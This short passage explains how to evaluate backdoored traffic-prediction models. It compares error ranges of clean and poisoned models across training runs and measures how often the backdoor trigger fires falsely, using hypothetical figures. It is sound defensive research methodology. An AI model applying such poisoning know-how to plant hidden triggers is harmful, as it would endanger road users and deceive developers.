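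An evaluation should also report the range of errors across training runs. If the clean models' mean errors run from 0.9 to 1.1 metres and the poisoned models' from 1.0 to 1.2, a developer can't identify a poisoned model from its mean error. If the worst-scene errors run from 3.8 to 4.2 metres for clean models and from 5.2 to 6.0 for poisoned ones, a developer who has a clean model for comparison can use the worst-scene error to tell them apart.

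To measure false activations, the researchers repeat the test with a car that brakes half as hard and with one that brakes in the next lane. Suppose the poisoned models predict the cut-in in 12% of these scenes and the clean models in 2%. If a search of recorded traffic finds such braking in one of every 1,000 scenes, the backdoor adds about one false cut-in prediction per 10,000 ordinary scenes.
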